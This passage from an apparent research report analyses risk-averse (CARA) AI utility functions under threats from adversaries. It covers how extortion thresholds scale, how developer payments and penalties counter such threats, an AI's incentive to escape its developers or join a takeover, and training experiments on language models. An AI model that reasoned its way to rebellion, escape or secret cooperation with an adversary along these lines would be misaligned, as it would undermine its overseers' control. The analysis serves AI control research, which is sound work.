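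They also consider an AI that values wealth only for what it can buy. This AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and it can always spend a dollar to make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. This utility has a ceiling of 1, which it approaches as p grows, but it has no floor, because there could always be more red paperclips.

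This AI would turn down a gamble that almost certainly yields arbitrarily many blue paperclips but has a 1-in-100-million chance of yielding 2,000 red ones. The utility of 2,000 red paperclips is 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, so that chance lowers the AI's expected utility by about 4.85. If its score is now zero, blue paperclips can raise its utility by at most 1. It would rather accept 157 red paperclips for certain than take the gamble.

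A threatener could exploit this fear. Suppose the AI's score is zero, and it has a credence of 1 in 100 million that someone will make a batch of red paperclips if it refuses a demand, and zero if it complies. The table shows how many points the AI would give up to avoid this risk. For comparison, the table also includes a risk-neutral AI with no bounds and a CARA AI that treats anything worse than 200 red paperclips as equal to 200.

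| Red paperclips threatened | Risk-neutral AI gives up | CARA AI without a floor gives up | CARA AI with a floor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.000006 |
| 2,000 | 0.00002 | 177 | 0.000006 |
| 3,000 | 0.00003 | 1,158 | 0.000006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 8,158 | 0.000006 |

Once the threat is well above 2,000 red paperclips, each extra paperclip makes the CARA AI without a floor give up about one more point. The risk-neutral AI has no floor either, but its utility falls linearly rather than exponentially. Training an AI to have CARA without a floor could therefore make it far easier to mug than leaving it risk-neutral.

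Making α smaller only means that a threat has to be larger to work. With α at 0.000001, the AI would hardly react to a tiny chance of 2,000 red paperclips, but the same chance of 20 million would affect its expected utility as much as 2,000 did before.

Designers could add a floor, but they would lose some of CARA's advantages. Apart from risk neutrality, only CARA makes an agent's choices independent of its other wealth. With a floor, the right choice would sometimes depend on how close the AI thought it was to its floor, which its trainers would need to know. If someone had already pushed the AI down to its floor, it would also have nothing to lose by rebelling, which is the situation Thornley and MacAskill want to avoid.

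### Threats to the AI's wealth

The critic first considered an AI that values its own wealth and has a floor at zero. An adversary orders it to help secretly with a takeover. If the AI doesn't try its hardest, the adversary will destroy it and everything it owns. If it does and the takeover succeeds, the adversary will keep it safe and provide for it. The critic thought the AI would give in, because this seems to be the best way to avoid ending up with nothing.

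Thornley replied that the developers can ruin the AI too, by taking away its wealth if it helps the adversary. To see how the two threats compare, suppose that either one would leave the AI at its floor. As before, q1 and q0 are the AI's credences that the adversary will strike if it refuses and if it complies. Let d1 and d0 be its credences that the developers will punish it in the same two cases. If complying costs the AI nothing else, it gives in when this makes it more likely to keep its wealth:

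(1 − q0)(1 − d0) > (1 − q1)(1 − d1).

For example, suppose the adversary will strike with probability 10% if the AI refuses and 4% if it complies. There is also a 1% chance that the developers will punish the AI by mistake if it refuses. The AI refuses if it thinks the developers are more than about 7% likely to punish it for complying.

Thornley expects the developers to win this contest easily. They can watch the AI closely, and all they have to do is stop paying it. The adversary probably can't watch the AI as well, so it might spare an AI that refused or punish one that complied. Its threat is also harder to carry out, and the AI may suspect the message is a test.

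The AI's floor helps the developers because the adversary gains nothing by threatening something worse than ruin. The ceiling helps too. An AI with $800 already has a utility of 0.9997, so the adversary can hardly influence it by promising more wealth.

If the threatener demands money, however, an AI with $394 would pay about $5 to remove a 0.1% chance of losing everything, while one with $4,000 would pay about $3,300. Paying an AI ten times more than necessary therefore makes it much more lucrative to extort.

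### When payment can soften the harm

In the critic's second example, the AI cares about paperclips and has no utility floor, and the adversary threatens to make red paperclips. Thornley's reply relies on the idea of mitigating a catastrophe, which means making it less bad without preventing it.

If the AI has made 394 blue paperclips, a catastrophe is about 51 times less bad on the CARA curve (e^3.94 is about 51), however many red paperclips there are. Mitigating a catastrophe is therefore almost as good for the AI as preventing it.

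Thornley and MacAskill apply this to an AI that faces a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, and success would prevent the red paperclips, so rebelling cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20% but gives the AI a 51% chance of receiving its $394 and spending it on blue paperclips, so the chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips to offset it is only 9.8%. The AI cooperates, even though this makes a catastrophe twice as likely.

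The same idea applies to a threat. The worst outcome happens if the adversary carries out the threat and the AI fails to mitigate it. Let g1 be the AI's credence that mitigation will fail if it refuses the adversary's demand, and g0 its credence that mitigation will fail if it complies. Thornley's condition for giving in is that q1g1 is larger than q0g0, or

q1/q0 > g0/g1.

The ratio on the left measures how many times more likely the adversary is to strike if the AI refuses than if it complies. The ratio on the right measures how many times more likely mitigation is to fail if the AI complies than if it refuses. The developers influence the second ratio because their payments fund the mitigation. The AI gives in only if the adversary can make its strike depend more strongly on whether the AI complies than the developers can make successful mitigation depend on it.

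Suppose the adversary has a 10% chance of striking if the AI refuses and a 2% chance if it complies, so the adversary's ratio is 5. Mitigation has a 10% chance of failing if the AI refuses and a 98% chance if it complies, because an AI that complies will probably lose its pay. The developers' ratio is therefore 9.8. The worst outcome requires both a strike and failed mitigation, so its probability is 1% if the AI refuses and 1.96% if it complies. The AI therefore refuses. If mitigation had a 49% chance of failing after a refusal, the developers' ratio would be only 2 and the AI would comply.

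Thornley and MacAskill's figures for instructions that increase the risk of catastrophe also show how reliable payment has to be under a threat. An AI that is 50% confident it would still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe will follow an instruction that doubles the risk. At 90% confidence, it tolerates a tenfold increase, and at 99.9%, a thousandfold increase. If an AI that gives in is certain to lose its pay, an adversary's ratio has the same effect as one of these increases.

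An adversary's mistakes about what the AI did limit how many times more likely it is to strike after a refusal than after compliance. If it wants to punish only refusals but misjudges the AI's behaviour one time in five, this ratio can't exceed four.

### Why the size of the demand can drop out

Thornley's condition doesn't include c, what the AI loses by complying. When the threatened harm is extreme and the AI's utility has no floor, the worst outcome dominates its expected utility, so what it gives up in every other outcome hardly matters. If the adversary's ratio is larger, the AI will give up all its blue paperclips in the worlds where the adversary doesn't strike.

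Any loss that the AI would also suffer in the worst outcome still matters, because it makes that outcome even worse. With α at 0.01, losing 100 points of score in every outcome makes the catastrophe about 2.7 times as bad. If mitigation is equally likely to fail either way, an adversary with a ratio of 5 can make the AI give up at most about 161 points, however many red paperclips the adversary threatens to make. The table in the earlier section had no such limit because it was based on the assumption that complying would guarantee safety.

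A floor brings the size of the demand back. Suppose an unmitigated catastrophe would leave the AI at its floor, m, and a mitigated one would cost it nothing. The AI gives in only if

c ≤ (q1g1 − q0g0)(u − m)/(1 − q0g0).

This is the condition from the start of the report, with q1g1 and q0g0 in place of q1 and q0. Suppose the chance of the worst outcome is five in a million if the AI refuses and one in a million if it complies. An AI without a utility floor gives in if the threat is extreme enough, while an AI with a floor refuses any demand that lowers its utility by more than about four-millionths of the distance between its utility and the floor.

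### Harm that payment can't soften

The critic objected that an adversary could choose a harm that the AI can't mitigate. For example, the adversary could threaten to create red paperclips and then permanently prevent anyone from making blue ones. If mitigation would fail whatever the AI did, the developers' ratio would be about 1, and the AI would give in whenever q1 was larger than q0. This is Pascal's mugging again, so even a one-in-a-trillion gap between q1 and q0 would be enough to make the AI give in if the harm was extreme enough.

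The critic thought the developers could protect the AI only by making an equally terrible threat, which they would presumably find unethical. Thornley suggested that they could instead promise to pay the AI extra for good evidence that someone was threatening it. This would make mitigation less likely to fail after a refusal. But it only works if the AI can use the extra money before the adversary strikes, or in a way the adversary can't undo.

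Thornley also thought the developers could make a much smaller threat of their own. Suppose they threaten to make 400 red paperclips if they catch the AI helping an adversary, and they would catch it half the time. If the adversary strikes too, the extra red paperclips make the catastrophe about 55 times worse for the AI. The adversary's ratio would then have to exceed about 28 instead of 1, even if it threatened to make a million red paperclips. He wasn't sure whether developers would find this acceptable, and he thought it might not be necessary.

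An adversary also has to know what an AI values to threaten it effectively, and Thornley thought that developers might be able to keep this secret. But secrecy could be harder to maintain under Thornley and MacAskill's plan to pay misaligned AIs to reveal their real goals so that researchers can study them. An adversary who got hold of the results would know what to threaten.

How much there is to threaten also depends on what the AI values. Thornley and MacAskill advise against giving a CARA AI the goal of only maximising welfare. Such an AI might reject an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good because it carried a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. A threat to bring about a hellish future would influence this AI as much as a threat involving red paperclips would influence the other AI.

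They think risk aversion fits better with AIs that follow instructions within constraints. For these AIs, a catastrophe is an outcome in which they themselves seriously disobey or break a rule. An adversary can't cause this just by harming somebody, so the adversary has less to threaten these AIs with.

### When the developers are the danger

The reply to the first example relied on the developers' power to ruin the AI, and the critic based another objection on that power. Once the AI is fairly rich, its next payment adds very little to its utility, so it obeys mainly because the developers can take away its wealth and can protect it from other people who might. But the developers might also ruin the AI by accident, or because of a change in politics or management. This risk accumulates for as long as the AI depends on them, whereas it has to risk an escape attempt only once, so the critic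 expected the AI to prefer escape eventually.

Thornley replied that a CARA AI would be too short-sighted to try to escape. However much it has, it always wants about $400 more and cares very little about anything beyond that. If it gets $10 a day, it will have the next $400 in 40 days. If there is a 1% chance each year that the developers will ruin it, the chance of that in the next 40 days is only about 0.1%. An escape attempt with a 5% chance of failure would put the $400 at much greater risk.

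His reply assumes that the AI can keep what it has earned. The critic's argument is much stronger if the developers can empty the AI's account at any time, because the AI then risks losing its past wages as well as the next $400. If the chance that they empty it is 1% a year, the chance over a century is about 63%. If the AI has already spent its wages on something that nobody can undo, such as paperclips in a safe place, only its future pay is at stake. Letting AIs spend their wages quickly would therefore reduce their fear of their developers and leave outside threateners with less to take.

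The two also disagreed about how cooperative the arrangement is. The critic compared it to capturing something a scientist treasures, then making the scientist work for a nominal wage to keep it safe. Thornley preferred to compare it to paying someone so much that they want almost nothing else, but firing them if they try to undermine their employer. The developers are making the AI an offer if it would have had nothing without them, but they are threatening it if it counts its wealth as already its own.

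### Winner-take-all conflict

The critic also doubted that any realistic set of goals would make an AI risk-averse about resources in the way that CARA requires. Suppose the universe will end up either full of red paperclips or free of them, depending on who wins an all-out war. A small amount of money is then almost useless to the AI because it can't affect the outcome, while an amount large enough to make winning possible is extremely valuable. The AI would prefer a small chance of the larger amount to a near-certainty of the smaller one, even though its utility function over paperclips is CARA.

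Thornley accepted that the AI would care only about winning if it was sure that nothing else could help. He thought such certainty was unlikely, and that even a fairly small chance of reducing the harm in other ways would make the AI risk-averse again.

Whether a small probability is enough depends on how likely the AI is to win the war. Suppose the AI can choose between a 90% chance of ordinary pay and a 50% chance of seizing vast resources. With some probability, ordinary pay would be enough to mitigate the harm, and vast resources would then be enough too. If it isn't, only winning the war would help, and the AI would need vast resources to have any chance of winning.

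| Chance that vast resources would win the war | The AI prefers ordinary pay if the probability that it can mitigate the harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 100% | 56% |

A slight hope of mitigation therefore won't make an AI cautious if it expects vast resources to guarantee victory. Thornley's reply is more convincing if the AI thinks it would probably lose the war anyway.

### What experiments with language models show

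Most of this exchange assumes that training has given the AI something close to CARA. Developers can afford to train AIs only on small gambles, so the AIs have to apply what they learn to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it to choose cautiously at low stakes through several methods, including training on worked answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Thornley and MacAskill report that the model's risk aversion carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

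Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, using two Qwen models and two Gemma models. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with α at 0.01, and trained each model to respond as it would with the description in front of it. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as decisions about personal finance or computing budgets, and left out the kind of multiple-choice gamble used in the main test.

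In one question from that test, the model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble fails, it loses everything. A risk-neutral agent should choose the larger prize. A CARA agent should choose the smaller one, because either prize would bring it close to its maximum utility and the smaller one carries less risk of losing everything. A threatened AI faces a similar choice, although this question involves no threat.

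The Gemma models learned the character well, while the Qwen models learned it less fully. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the CARA answer 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained with older methods from Zhang and colleagues did so 46% to 57% of the time. With the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. A model's caution may therefore depend on how a decision is presented, which would matter if threats arrived in a form training hadn't covered.

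Some of the models' mistakes would probably affect how they responded to threats. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles in every question that tested for this. An AI with the same tendency might pay even more to avoid a small risk than a CARA agent would. All four models also came to prefer rewards that arrive sooner, which could make them care less about distant threats and more about immediate ones. Training increased some models' expressed desire to survive and reduced it in others, so it is unclear whether it would make them more or less afraid of destruction.

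Some of the character descriptions also assigned utilities to gains and losses, such as about −0.00005 for a gain of $1,000 and about −148 for a loss of $500. This scale differs from the one above, but the choices are the same. Under this formula, utility falls without limit as losses grow. A model that learned it exactly would have a ceiling but no floor, and would be in the same position as the AI that hates red paperclips.

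Neither study tested how the models would respond to an adversary. The models chose between gambles with given probabilities, mostly in hypothetical situations, and didn't have to judge whether complying with someone would make harm less likely. Thornley co-authored both studies, so an independent replication would be useful.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that reasoning models respond in much the same way whether a risky choice is about gains or losses, while conversational models are more sensitive to the wording. A conversational AI might therefore give in to a threat to take away $40 but not to an equivalent threat to withhold a $40 bonus, although an agent that maximises expected utility would treat the two threats alike.

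A more direct test would vary the probability that harm follows a refusal, the probability that it follows compliance, and the size of the harm. If a model has a floor, it should stop giving up more once the threatened harm reaches that floor. If it has learned CARA without a floor, it should keep giving up more as the threatened harm grows, even when that harm is very unlikely.
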